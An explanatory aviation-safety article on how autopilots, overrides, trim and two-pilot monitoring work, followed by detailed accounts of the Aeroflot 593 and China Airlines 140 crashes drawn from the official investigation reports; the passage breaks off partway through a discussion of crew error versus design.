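# Autopilot override, pilot incapacitation and cockpit systems that brief a co-pilot

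## How autopilots, overrides and two-pilot crews work

An autopilot moves an aircraft's flight controls to hold or follow what the crew has selected, such as an altitude, a compass heading or the radio beam that leads down to a runway. Airliners and many light aircraft have one. Designers let pilots overrule the autopilot because sensors fail, crews enter wrong numbers and weather can be unexpected. Being able to overrule it is dangerous when the person at the controls has no training, has misread the situation, has passed out or wants the aircraft to crash. Airliners therefore also rely on a second pilot, whose job includes noticing when something is wrong with the first.

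### What an autopilot senses and moves

Most modern autopilot installations combine a flight director, a computer that works out what the aircraft should do next, with servos, the electric actuators that move the control surfaces. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses a simple turn as an example. The pilot sets a heading of 270 degrees, which is due west. The flight director compares that with the present heading and angle of bank, works out which way to turn and how far, and picks a suitable bank, usually 30 degrees or less. The servos then move the control surfaces to make the turn. The system's inputs are airspeed, altitude, attitude, heading, position, the settings on the pilot's panel and feedback from the servos, none of which describes the pilot's condition.

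A mode is the task an autopilot is currently performing. Heading mode holds a compass heading, altitude hold keeps a height, vertical speed mode climbs or descends at a constant rate, approach mode follows a beam to the runway, and go-around mode climbs away from an abandoned landing. A sideways mode and a vertical mode usually run at the same time, so the crew has at least two to keep track of. Each mode does only its own task. In heading mode the autopilot does not follow the programmed route and, as the FAA puts it, "will fly the selected heading until fuel starvation". In vertical speed mode, if the pilot selects a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the autopilot keeps raising the nose until the wing stalls, meaning the airflow breaks away from the wing and it loses most of its lift.

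To select a mode, the pilot turns a knob to set the target, presses a button and then checks a display to see what the autopilot has accepted. The check matters because a mode can be active or only armed, meaning it will take over once some condition is met. In a climb to 7,000 feet, for example, vertical speed mode can be active while altitude hold is armed. Near 7,000 feet, the autopilot enters a capture phase lasting a few seconds, then switches to altitude hold. Changing a setting during this phase usually cancels the capture, and the aircraft climbs past the chosen altitude. Missed altitudes are among the mishaps pilots most often report to NASA's safety reporting system.

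The labels for these modes typically run along the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows the horizon, speed and height. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes a scheme in which armed modes are white and active ones green, and a mode that has just gone from armed to active appears in reversed colours for ten seconds. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which gives guidance to aircraft makers, says experience in service has shown that labels alone may not make a busy crew aware of a mode change.

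### Elevator, ailerons and trim

Three sets of hinged surfaces steer an aeroplane. The ailerons, on the trailing edges of the wings, roll it left or right. The rudder, on the fin, swings the nose sideways. The elevator, on the trailing edge of the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), raises or lowers the nose. According to the FAA's *Flight Controls*, pulling the control column back tilts the elevator's rear edge up, so the air pushes the tail down and the nose rises. In small aircraft, cables and rods connect the cockpit controls to these surfaces. Larger aircraft add hydraulic power, and fly-by-wire aircraft replace the mechanical link with an electrical one.

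Pilots would tire if they had to hold a steady push or pull for hours, so aircraft have trim, which sets the tail so that the aeroplane holds its attitude with no hand on the column. On most airliners, the entire tailplane pivots to do this. SKYbrary's *Trimmable Horizontal Stabiliser*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, says this provides "tremendous trimming power" across the whole speed range. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, an engineering column, explains that jets need this power because the centre of lift moves backwards near maximum speed and forces the nose down, and extending the flaps and slats for landing does the same. If the elevator had to counteract those forces, the pilot would have little elevator movement left for manoeuvring.

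The drawback of this arrangement is that the tailplane can overpower the elevator. The tailplane has a much larger area, so a small change in its angle can cancel a large movement of the elevator. Normally both work in the same direction. But if a pilot pushes the column forward while the autopilot is holding altitude, the autopilot detects a disturbance and trims nose-up to correct it. If the pilot pushes harder, the tailplane moves further. For a while the elevator and tailplane roughly balance, and the flight path may look almost normal. If the pilot then lets go, the elevator no longer opposes the tailplane and the nose pitches up sharply. If the tailplane has moved far enough, even holding the column fully forward may not bring the nose down.

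The same thing happens on a smaller scale in light aircraft. The FAA warns that if a pilot puts pressure on the column in altitude hold, the autopilot will "trim against you". It tells pilots never to "help" an autopilot, because in more than a few cases the trim ran to its limit and the aircraft crashed.

### Ways to overrule the automation

Pilots ordinarily take over from the autopilot by disconnecting it, which means switching it off so that only the pilot moves the controls. US regulations for airliners, in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, require a quick-disconnect button on each pilot's control wheel. (The eCFR is a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the federal code.) They also require a light and a sound whenever the autopilot disconnects, to alert the pilots that one of them must now fly. The automatic engine control, or autothrust, has separate disconnect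 buttons on the thrust levers, so it may stay on after a pilot disconnects the autopilot.

The aircraft may be out of trim when the autopilot disconnects. If one wing has ice on it or holds more fuel than the other, an autopilot can keep the wings level for a long time by applying more and more aileron, while the crew sees nothing unusual. When it disconnects, that correction stops and the aircraft rolls. The FAA knows of autopilots that worked normally at the limit of their authority until they disconnected and the crew lost control. Under the heading "bark before bite", it asks manufacturers to provide an alert before the autopilot disconnects.

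The instinctive way to override an autopilot is to apply force to the controls. On some airliner types, about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) on the column or wheel disconnects the autopilot. Some aircraft have higher thresholds for approach and landing, when an accidental disconnection would be most serious. The threshold must be low enough for a pilot to exceed deliberately, but high enough that bumping the column while leaving the seat does not disconnect the autopilot. In many light aircraft, the servos drive the controls through a simple clutch, which slips when the pilot applies firm pressure to the yoke.

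A pilot can also leave the autopilot on and select another mode. This is often the quickest remedy if the crew knows what the new mode will do, which varies by aircraft. On the type covered by a US Army flight manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, selecting go-around disconnects the autopilot, and the pilot follows a displayed command to raise the nose to seven degrees. On other types, the autopilot flies the climb itself.

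A short circuit can keep an autopilot servo running whichever button the pilot presses. The last resort is to cut the power, which in a light aircraft may mean finding and pulling a circuit breaker, the switch that isolates one electrical circuit. A breaker may feed more equipment than its label suggests, so the FAA tells pilots to pull one only when the aircraft's manual says to. The FAA does not accept circuit breakers as a means of disconnecting an airliner's autopilot.

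The FAA defines an override as a crew action meant to prevent, oppose or alter what the automation is doing without first disconnecting it. The effect depends on the design. If the override disconnects the autopilot, the pilot has sole control and a warning signals the disconnection. If the autopilot keeps working, it and the pilot both control the aircraft, and the pilot's elevator inputs and the autopilot's trim can start to oppose each other. US rules now forbid an autopilot to create a hazard in this way. The pilot may not know they are overriding the autopilot, since a light, steady pressure can stay below the disconnection threshold indefinitely. Some aircraft offer control wheel steering as a safer compromise. *TM 1-1510-225-10* describes a system in which the servos disengage only while the pilot holds down a switch on the wheel.

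### Envelope protection

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Envelope protection limits what a pilot's input can do near the edges of that range. Older, simpler versions include mechanical stops, which restrict how far the controls travel, and the stick pusher, fitted to many jets, which moves the column forward as the wing approaches a stall. Fly-by-wire allows finer limits because a computer processes the pilot's input before the control surfaces move. If a pilot holds the stick hard over, a protected aircraft will bank to a set angle and stay there.

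Envelope protection can override the pilot, but only over a narrow range of actions. It differs from the limits inside an autopilot, which restrict the autopilot's own commands and stop applying when it disconnects. A fly-by-wire aircraft normally keeps its envelope protection with the autopilot off. Basic limits on speed and attitude take no account of the ground, so they will not stop an aircraft from descending into a hillside with its wings level and its speed normal.

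### The two-pilot crew

An airline crew consists of a captain, who commands the flight, and a co-pilot, or first officer. At any time, one of them is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who checks the flying, operates systems, usually handles the radio, and speaks up about problems. Either can take either role, so a captain may spend a whole flight monitoring a co-pilot. According to *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a paper by the pilots' union ALPA on proposals to leave one pilot alone in the cruise, a main safeguard of the present system is that airlines train pilots to monitor and correct each other, and to manage the flight if the other pilot falls ill.

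Pilots do much of their monitoring through standard routines. In a cross-check, one pilot compares a setting or an instrument with what the other has just done or announced. A callout is a set phrase spoken at a specified moment. Most airlines require one as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, before the automatic chime sounds. The order matters because the chime is meant as a backup. After chimes became compulsory on commercial jets in the early 1970s, reports showed that some pilots were listening for the chime instead of watching the altimeter. When a distracted pilot missed the chime, nothing else remained to prevent the error.

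Read-back means repeating a message so that its sender can correct it. If a controller clears a flight to 11,000 feet and the pilot reads back 10,000, the controller has a chance to catch the mistake before the aircraft levels off at the wrong altitude. Pilots also use read-back when they hand over control, because it is very dangerous for each pilot to believe the other is flying. The pilot giving up the controls tells the other to take them, the other confirms having them, and the first repeats the original statement.

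An autopilot gives no such confirmation. It shows its mode on a screen but cannot detect whether anyone has noticed. The FAA suggests that the pilot compensate by saying aloud that the autopilot is going on and in which mode, then checking the display.

### Four conditions of the person at the controls

An untrained person, such as a passenger, lacks the skill to fly the aircraft. A licensed pilot can also be untrained in using a particular autopilot, because two otherwise identical aircraft may have autopilots with quite different functions.

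A confused pilot is qualified and awake but misunderstands what the aircraft is doing. In one common case, the pilot loses track of whether the autopilot is carrying out the steering commands, which the flight director displays either way.

Incapacitation is a pilot's loss of the ability to do the job. SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation* lists gastroenteritis as by far the most common cause, while most recorded deaths of pilots at work come from heart and circulatory disease. Incapacitation is obvious when the pilot collapses, has a seizure or is in severe pain. According to Transport Canada's *Pilot Incapacitation*, a pilot with subtle incapacitation may lose skill or judgement with little or no outward sign, and the loss may show only under stress. Lack of oxygen, low blood sugar, extreme fatigue, alcohol and drugs can all cause it. CAA New Zealand's *Medical Incapacitation* gives the example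 of a very small stroke that affects only the ability to do complex calculations.

Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, found in *National Jet Systems pilot incapacitation training* that one airline had procedures for incapacitation but did not teach crews to identify or respond to its subtle forms. The airline has since changed its training. The subtle signs are hard to teach because healthy pilots show them too. African Pilot (2025), reporting on a paper by the international pilots' federation, lists a lapse in attention, an unusual silence and a missed checklist item.

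Confusion and subtle incapacitation can look identical to the other pilot, since a pilot short of oxygen may make the same wrong move as one who has misread the display. A few words about the mode may be enough to correct a confused pilot, but if the pilot is incapacitated, the other pilot has to take over the controls.

A hostile pilot intends to do harm. They may be skilled, awake and well informed, and can answer every challenge correctly, so safeguards designed to detect error or illness may miss them.

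### Three questions for every case

Final authority is the right to decide what the controls do when pilot and automation disagree. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies automation by how it divides work with the pilot, applying the scale to single tasks rather than whole aircraft. Assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot watches and can take over. Alternative automation needs no watching while it runs, though the pilot can still do the task. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing it. An ordinary autopilot is supervised, so the pilot has final authority, and the scheme assumes that the pilot is fit to use it. With two pilots, disagreements between them must also be settled.

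The established way for one pilot to detect that the other is unfit is to talk to them. Transport Canada advises action once a pilot fails to respond normally to two consecutive challenges, or to a single significant warning such as a call that the aircraft is too low. This requires a second person who is present, alert and willing to act on a suspicion. If both pilots pass out with the autopilot on, the aircraft will probably continue along its planned route, and the first sign of trouble to people on the ground may be unanswered radio calls, according to SKYbrary.

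The remaining person may be a co-pilot in the next seat, a colleague returning from a rest, or a passenger who has never touched the controls. Each needs to know who or what is flying, in which mode, what has gone wrong and what can still be done. A conventional cockpit provides a warning sound, some coloured labels and whatever the other pilot can say. Engineers have begun to build machines that would provide more, and commonly call them assistants. The FAA objects to the word, arguing that treating a tool as a person misleads pilots about what it can do.

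## Aeroflot 593, 1994: a boy overrides the autopilot

Aeroflot flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed into a wooded hillside in southern Siberia on the night of 22 March 1994, killing all 75 people aboard. A pilot's fifteen-year-old son had been sitting in the captain's seat with his hands on the control wheel. The fullest account is the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308, registration F-OGQS*, which draws on the two flight recorders, simulator runs and test flights at Toulouse. Its times are in UTC, seven hours behind local time.

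### The demonstration

The captain in command was resting in the cabin. The relief captain, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, was in the left seat and the co-pilot, Igor Piskarev, was in the right. Kudrinsky's children, Yana, 13, and Eldar, 15, were also in the cockpit, along with V. E. Makarov, another of the airline's captains, travelling as a passenger. The autopilot was holding 10,100 metres (about 33,000 feet) and following the programmed route in navigation mode.

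At 17:43 Kudrinsky gave Yana his seat without formally handing control to Piskarev. He then used the autopilot panel to make it seem that she was flying. He selected heading mode, turned the knob left to bank the aircraft, turned it back to the right and returned to navigation mode. Yana put almost no force on the wheel, and the aircraft returned to its heading. According to an unofficial transcript in The Seattle Times' *Tape Reveals Kids Got Flying Lesson Before Crash*, Kudrinsky told her not to touch the red autopilot button. He may have thought it was the only thing within her reach that could do harm.

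Eldar took the seat just before 17:52, and at 17:54:25 he asked whether he could turn the wheel. His father let him. Eldar turned it three or four degrees left and held it there for three seconds against a force of about 10 kilograms, while the autopilot moved the right aileron to counter the roll. Kudrinsky then selected heading mode and turned the knob left as before. The autopilot was now moving the ailerons in the direction Eldar was pushing, so the force on the wheel fell.

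The trouble began as the aircraft turned back to its route. Kudrinsky turned the knob right and selected navigation mode at 17:55:07, and the aircraft rolled into a 15-degree right bank. To come out of the bank, the autopilot had to move the ailerons to the left, but the control wheels stayed three to five degrees to the right because someone was holding them. The linkage between the ailerons stretches a little, so the right aileron moved while the left one did not. The investigators used the growing mismatch between the two to estimate the force on the wheels.

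Between 17:55:25 and 17:55:29 that force reached 11 to 13 kilograms. A torque limiter, which gives way when the twisting load on it is too great, then disconnected the autopilot's aileron actuator from the linkage. The threshold given in the manual was higher, at 15 to 17 kilograms. The autopilot stayed on and still controlled height, but it no longer controlled the ailerons, so the roll now depended on whoever was holding the wheels.

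According to the summary in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994*, the wheel was blocked in neutral. The ministry's account puts it slightly to the right, which better explains why the aircraft began rolling right as soon as the autopilot released control.

### No light and no sound

The Russian Ministry of Transport found that the A310 had neither a lamp nor a sound to signal that the aileron actuator had separated. A common version of the story, in which the crew missed a silent warning light at this point, is therefore wrong. MiGFlug's *Aeroflot 593* (2026), a post on an aviation blog, makes the same correction. The displays kept showing the selected mode, although the autopilot had stopped doing half of it. The first display change the investigators mention came about 20 seconds later, when the bank passed 45 degrees and some routine information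 disappeared from the primary flight display.

Piskarev might still have felt the separation through his hands. A pilot who pushes against an autopilot alone feels the resistance build and then drop, and the investigators thought an experienced pilot could not have missed it. But a spring rod links the A310's two control wheels, and the investigators concluded that Eldar and Piskarev were both holding on. The total force dropped from 11–13 kilograms to 5–7, and each of them felt only a share of that drop. Piskarev could easily have attributed the change to something Eldar was doing, and Eldar did not know that an autopilot could disconnect.

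The evidence that Piskarev was holding his wheel is indirect, because the recorder logged aileron positions, not the force on each wheel. The investigators relied on small oscillations of the right aileron during the separation. In the simulator, the aileron moved smoothly if one wheel was simply held still.

At first the aircraft rolled at between 0.4 and 1 degree a second, too gently for anyone to feel. At 17:55:36, with the bank at 20 degrees, the ailerons moved a little further to the right, and the roll sped up to between 2 and 2.5 degrees a second. An extra push of one or two kilograms on a control wheel would have been enough to move the ailerons, but the investigators could not establish which wheel it came from.

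In that same second Eldar asked, "Why is it turning?" The investigators noted that he was the first to notice but did not explain why. The adults' attention was elsewhere. Kudrinsky had spent 24 seconds talking to Yana, and the control column may have hidden part of the attitude display from where he stood behind the left seat. Eldar had been told to watch the ground as the aircraft turned, so he was probably the only person in the cockpit paying attention to the turn, and he had no expectations about what the autopilot should be doing.

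Makarov soon suggested that the aircraft was turning into a holding area, where aircraft circle while waiting, and Piskarev agreed. The navigation display may have supported this explanation by showing a false, curved course line, as happened later in a simulator and on a test flight. Because the autopilot still showed navigation mode, the pilots could mistake a turn that nobody had asked for as part of the route.

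The investigators cited research suggesting that a pilot needs 10 to 11 seconds to take in the instruments again after a distraction as long as Kudrinsky's. The aircraft reached its operating limit of 45 degrees of bank 13 seconds after Eldar's question.

### Why holding height led to a stall

In a bank, part of the wing's lift points sideways, and only the rest holds the aircraft up. To hold altitude at a bank angle φ, the wing has to produce lift equal to 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight. That is about 4 per cent more than the weight at 15 degrees, 41 per cent more at 45 degrees and 56 per cent more at 50 degrees.

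The autopilot could no longer reduce the bank, but it still held height by raising the nose, which increased the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The autothrottle added power to maintain speed. Past 45 degrees of bank, these corrections were not enough, and the aircraft began to descend. At 17:55:52, with the bank just over 50 degrees and the load at 1.6 times normal, the airframe started to buffet, or shake, as air began to separate from the wing.

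Over the next two seconds the angle of attack jumped from 4.5 to 10 degrees, although the elevator and tailplane had hardly moved. The A310 was known to pitch up by itself at such angles when its centre of gravity was this far back. In August 1994 test pilots reproduced the effect while flying by hand. The nose rose much more slowly than on Flight 593, because another automatic system was damping the movement, and they corrected it in time.

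If the autopilot had disconnected completely, the aircraft would still have rolled, because the control wheels were being held to the right, and left alone it would probably have gone into a spiral dive. But the autopilot would not have been pulling the nose up towards a stall, and an alarm would have sounded at about 15 degrees of bank. With only a partial disconnection, the aircraft held its height and speed almost normally until the bank was extreme.

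### The attempts to recover

Piskarev turned his wheel left at 17:55:54, with the bank at 63 degrees. Kudrinsky had just shouted to hold the column, and Eldar, who seems to have taken him literally, kept the left wheel near neutral. This held back the left aileron and most of the left wing's spoilers, the panels that help roll the aircraft by reducing lift. The investigators judged that this did not decide the outcome, because the ailerons were already losing their effect at the high angle of attack. Piskarev needed to disconnect the autopilot and push the column forward before rolling level. As the aircraft lost height, the autopilot raised the elevator further, and the wing stalled.

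Alarms now began to sound. The warnings for lost height and autopilot disconnection had priority over the stall warning, which came five seconds late and lasted only four seconds. At 17:56:11, more than 40 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected from the ailerons, a force of over 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the rest of the autopilot. This time a warning sounded. Nobody pressed the button to cancel it, so it repeated every three seconds until the end of the flight.

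Piskarev was badly placed to fly because he was 160 centimetres tall, his seat was almost fully back and his feet did not reach the pedals. He brought the aircraft out of its steep bank, but by then it was diving at up to 40 degrees and its indicated speed was rising towards 740 kilometres an hour. Pulling out of the dive put more than 4.6 times the normal load on the airframe, beyond its structural limit. Piskarev then called for idle power and kept the control column back, and the speed fell to around 200 kilometres an hour. Someone's foot pushed the left rudder pedal, perhaps Eldar's as he struggled out of the seat or Kudrinsky's as he climbed in. The aircraft stalled again and began to spin.

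Kudrinsky was back in his seat by 17:56:55. Sixteen seconds later the speed had recovered to 370 kilometres an hour and the rotation had slowed. The investigators believed that moving the elevator to neutral at this point would have been enough to make the aircraft controllable. The crew instead held the elevator fully nose-up, and the spin resumed. They stopped the rotation again at 17:57:56, 300 to 400 metres above the ground, and the aircraft hit the hillside five seconds later.

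### The ministry's findings

The ministry listed eight contributing factors. The first was Kudrinsky's decision to let his son sit in his seat and handle the controls, and the second was that he demonstrated unnecessary manoeuvres while out of that seat. The third was the force that Eldar and Piskarev together put on the wheels. The fourth was the crew's failure to notice the separation, which the ministry linked to the missing warning and to gaps in the manual and in training. The other four were the slight further turn of the wheels, the late recognition of the bank, the autopilot's continued attempt to hold height, and Piskarev's failure to disconnect the autopilot and push forward.

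A Soviet airworthiness standard and guidance from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, called for a clear indication when an autopilot disengaged unintentionally. The ministry concluded that such a signal could have alerted the crew in time. It recommended that Russian specialists work with the aircraft's designers to stop the autopilot from releasing the ailerons without warning, and to keep aircraft within their limits of bank and angle of attack. It also asked for changes to the A310 manual, tighter cockpit discipline and training in recovery from unusual attitudes.

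### Airbus's position and later changes

In April 1994 an unnamed Airbus spokesman told The Moscow Times (*Air Officials Wrangle Over Cause Of Crash*) that nothing in the limited information available suggested the aircraft was at fault. That September, after a Moscow magazine had published the cockpit transcript, Airbus declined to comment until the investigation was over. The ministry later confirmed that every system had worked without failure until the aircraft exceeded its load limit. This rules out a malfunction, but the aircraft was designed without the missing warning. Airbus's operating guidance did tell crews not to work against an engaged autopilot, and described the override as a safety mechanism for use outside normal operations.

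The airline's director said the company would owe the aircraft's owner $75 million if crew negligence had caused the crash. According to a television report, Airbus would pay if the cause was mechanical. The director denied that the children had played any part.

A French order that took effect in August 1994 does not appear to have been a response to flight 593. The revised version, DGAC's *Autopilot overriding protection* (1996), required modifications to the A310 and related types so that force on the control column would disconnect the autopilot. It deals only with pitch, where the danger is that the tailplane trims against the pilot. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1998) records that one of the Airbus service bulletins behind the order dates from December 1993, three months before the crash. The FAA (1994) attributed a related American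 proposal to an accident in which the crew may have attempted a go-around while out of trim. FlightGlobal's *Disconnect option* traces a change in European policy to the China Airlines crash at Nagoya in April 1994.

These changes would have done little to help flight 593. Its autopilot already disconnected under force on the column in cruise, as it did at 17:56:11, and the force that mattered earlier was on the wheel. A later order, DGAC's *Flight Control Computers (F.C.C.)* (2000), introduced new computers that changed how the autopilot switched modes and behaved near its speed limits. It does not mention a warning that the autopilot has disconnected from the ailerons either. MiGFlug reports no public evidence that Airbus changed the design because of the accident, but Airbus could have done so without a regulator's order, so whether it did remains an open question.

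### Discipline or design

The father's decision to let his child fly does not fully explain the crash, because Yana had sat in the same seat during the same manoeuvre and the aircraft came back to its heading. The breach of discipline became fatal when people pushed on the control wheels hard enough to disconnect the ailerons from the autopilot, and even then there was time to recover. Piskarev reacted about six seconds after the bank passed 45 degrees. If an alarm had sounded at the disconnection and he had reacted as quickly, he would have been correcting a bank of around 20 degrees. He might have been slower, with a boy in the other seat and his own seat so far back, but the aircraft would still have been much easier to recover.

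The missing warning was not solely to blame either. The autopilot disconnected from the ailerons because two people held the wheels against it, contrary to the manual's instructions. Kudrinsky could also have seen and corrected the bank much more easily from his own seat. But even without a child in the cockpit, a pilot slumped against the wheel could have applied the same steady force, and the displays would have kept showing navigation mode.

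According to the trade magazine Flight International, an early draft of the official report attributed the accident to an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than to pilot error or technical deficiencies. The final version is more specific and more useful. It also found that once the aircraft had stalled, two qualified pilots repeatedly held the nose up when they needed to lower it, a problem that neither the boy's presence nor the missing warning explains. Their training had never included recovery from steep bank and pitch angles.

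## China Airlines 140, 1994: a crew fights its autopilot

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, stalled and crashed beside the runway at Nagoya, Japan, on the evening of 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. Both autopilots stayed engaged, and for half a minute they held or moved the tailplane nose-up while the co-pilot pushed the nose down. On Aeroflot 593, five weeks earlier, the autopilot had instead stopped controlling the ailerons without warning. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, reconstructs the flight from Taipei almost second by second and gives times in UTC, nine hours behind local time in Japan.

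### From the go lever to the stall

The co-pilot was flying by hand down the radio beam to the runway, with the autopilots off and the captain monitoring. On the A300, a pilot abandons a landing by squeezing the go lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. At 11:14:05 the co-pilot triggered it by mistake. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission counted the lever's design as a contributing factor, because the fingers move the same way to work it as to grip the knob or pull the thrust back. In comments printed with the commission's report, Taiwan's aviation authority suggested that turbulence from the aircraft ahead had jolted the co-pilot's hand.

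Thrust rose, the flight director switched to go-around mode and the aircraft levelled off above the beam. Within five seconds the captain saw what had happened and told the co-pilot to "disengage it". At 11:14:18 one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The commission could not establish which one, because neither said anything clear about it. It thought they probably wanted the autopilots to bring the aircraft back to the beam in land mode, which follows the beam to the runway. But go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots engaged in that mode and began a climb.

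The commission's figures for what followed use pressure altitudes. At 500 feet on this scale, the aircraft was about 360 feet above the ground.

| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Tailplane, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 5.3° | 0–1° | Co-pilot triggers the go lever |
| 11:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | 3.5° | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode |
| 11:14:37 | 880 ft | 12.3° | 8.5° | Tailplane reaches its nose-up limit |
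| 11:14:49 | 700 ft | 12.3° | not given | Co-pilot disconnects the autopilots |
| 11:14:57 | 570 ft | 12.3° | 9.9° | Automatic stall protection adds thrust |
| 11:15:11 | 600 ft | 12.3° | column fully forward | Captain applies go-around thrust |

When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilots, the tailplane stayed where they had left it. Two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. He had reduced thrust to get back to the beam, and by 11:14:57 the speed had fallen to 127 knots. The angle of attack then passed 11.5 degrees and triggered alpha floor, a protection that applies maximum thrust to prevent a stall. The A300's engines hang below the wing, so extra thrust pushes the nose up.

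The captain took over at 11:15:03, pushed the column to its forward limit and pulled the thrust back, apparently still hoping to land, but the aircraft began to climb. Eight seconds later, with the nose 21.5 degrees up, he gave up the landing and increased thrust again. The nose rose to almost 53 degrees. The stall warning sounded at 11:15:25 but stopped after two seconds, probably because the speed had dropped below 75 knots and the computer no longer treated the angle-of-attack reading as valid. The aircraft reached about 1,730 feet, fell, and hit the ground 100 seconds after the co-pilot touched the lever.

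### Why pushing harder made things worse

Overriding the A300's autopilot in pitch affected only the elevator. A strong enough push mechanically separated the autopilot's actuator from the elevator, which the pilot could then move. A separate computer controlled the tailplane and kept following the autopilot's commands. In go-around mode the autopilot commanded a climb, so it trimmed the tailplane against the co-pilot, and pushing harder only made it trim further.

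For a few seconds the two inputs roughly cancelled out and the aircraft flew level. But between 11:14:18 and 11:14:37 the co-pilot added five degrees of nose-down elevator while the autopilot added seven degrees of nose-up tailplane. The A300's tailplane, including the elevator, has about three times the area of the elevator alone.

The aircraft started to descend at about 11:14:26, which made the pushing look effective. It descended partly because the co-pilot had cut the thrust, which lowers the nose on an aircraft with under-wing engines. From 11:14:30 the nose was rising again. By the time the tailplane reached its limit, the approach depended on low thrust and a heavy push, and any large increase in power would raise the nose further than the elevator could lower it. Alpha floor, which was designed to prevent a stall, then supplied that power and, with the tailplane fully nose-up, helped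 to cause one.

The captain was already pushing the column as far forward as it would go, and with the speed falling he seems to have hesitated to reduce thrust. His only other option was to restore the trim, using the switch on his control wheel, which worked now that the autopilots were off. He used it only in short bursts, and by 11:15:19 the tailplane had moved from 12.3 to 10.9 degrees. The commission took the short bursts as a sign that he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was. Taiwan's authority argued that he could manage only brief inputs while holding the column fully forward.

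### What the crew could see and feel

The A300 had an audible signal, called the whooler, that sounded when the tailplane moved, but not while an autopilot was in command. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, Airbus originally designed it to sound in both manual and automatic flight. The British authority then asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it in all automatic flight. The commission believed a continuous whooler would have led the crew to suspect something was wrong.

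The centre pedestal between the pilots held the other indications, two position scales and two white-striped trim wheels that turned as the tailplane moved. A pilot looking ahead at the runway could not see them, and the cockpit was dark. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator, described the wheels as essentially silent.

The co-pilot could feel the column resisting him. He seems to have pressed his trim switch three times, at 11:14:20, 11:14:34 and 11:14:39, probably to relieve the load. In most modes the switch would have disconnected the autopilot, but in go-around mode it did nothing. Taiwan's authority added that the increase in thrust had made the column heavy before the tailplane moved, which hid the start of the trimming.

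The captain could not feel that force, and the co-pilot did not mention it until after the disconnection. The commission thought the captain's rapid instructions had put the co-pilot under stress and taken away his independence as pilot flying. The captain could see GO AROUND on the mode display and pointed the mode out at 11:14:30 and 11:14:45, but he did not check whether the co-pilot had managed to change it.

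Pressing the land mode button, the obvious choice, could not cancel go-around mode. A pilot first had to select both another vertical mode and another lateral mode. Airbus's manual did not explain this properly. It described a selection that would remove GO AROUND from the display, although part of the go-around function remained active.

The captain may also have believed that the co-pilot could safely overpower the autopilots. The A300 allowed pilots to help the autopilot by hand while it was capturing the landing beam. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, on which he may have learned to expect something different. The commission could not tell whether he was relying on either kind of experience or had not noticed that the autopilots were on.

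### Earlier incidents and the missing modification

The FAA's case study of the accident, *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, describes three earlier incidents in which crews on Airbus A300s and A310s pushed against an engaged autopilot and ended up badly out of trim. All three crews regained control.

On 1 March 1985 an A300's autopilot levelled off at a selected altitude of 4,200 feet, but the crew wanted to keep descending. They pushed the control column forward, the tailplane moved to its nose-up limit, and when they added power the nose rose to 24 degrees. On 9 January 1989, at Helsinki, an A300 captain accidentally triggered the go levers at about 860 feet and pushed the column forward to continue the approach, much as the Nagoya co-pilot did. The nose rose above 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. He recovered by turning the manual trim wheel.

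The third and most violent incident occurred on 11 February 1991, when an A310 near Moscow began a go-around on a controller's instruction and the pilot pushed the column to make the climb less steep. The autopilot disconnected with the tailplane at its limit. The aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. It stalled, dived and climbed again, and on the fourth cycle it reached 11,755 feet. The crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still on.

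After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot put more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force on the column. The French authority approved it in March 1988. It did not apply in go-around mode or below 400 feet in an automatic landing. The Nagoya aircraft was built with this modification, so the same push would have disconnected its autopilots in most other modes.

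The incidents at Helsinki and Moscow both involved go-around mode, and on 24 June 1993 Airbus offered a second modification that extended the autopilot disconnection to that mode above 400 feet. It labelled the service bulletin "recommended", not "mandatory". The FAA notes that Airbus gave operational benefits and passenger comfort as the reasons for the change, although the company had developed it after dangerous incidents.

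China Airlines received the bulletin on 29 July 1993 and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. It had to send the computers to a workshop in Singapore, which did not start the work until December. None of the airline's computers broke down before the accident, so none were sent for modification. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the airline finished the modifications by 7 September 1994, four months after Taiwan's authority ordered it to act promptly.

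### Crew error or design

One argument against the crew is that the manual told pilots to disconnect the autopilot if they suspected abnormal behaviour, and not to steer against it. Both pilots had a disconnect button on the control wheel. They could also have accepted the go-around, which the autopilots were already flying and which is the normal response to an unstable approach. In *Resume of the Final Report of the Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee*, a summary based largely on an *Aviation Week* article, Ladkin (1996) wrote that pilots of all types found it very strange that the crew did neither.

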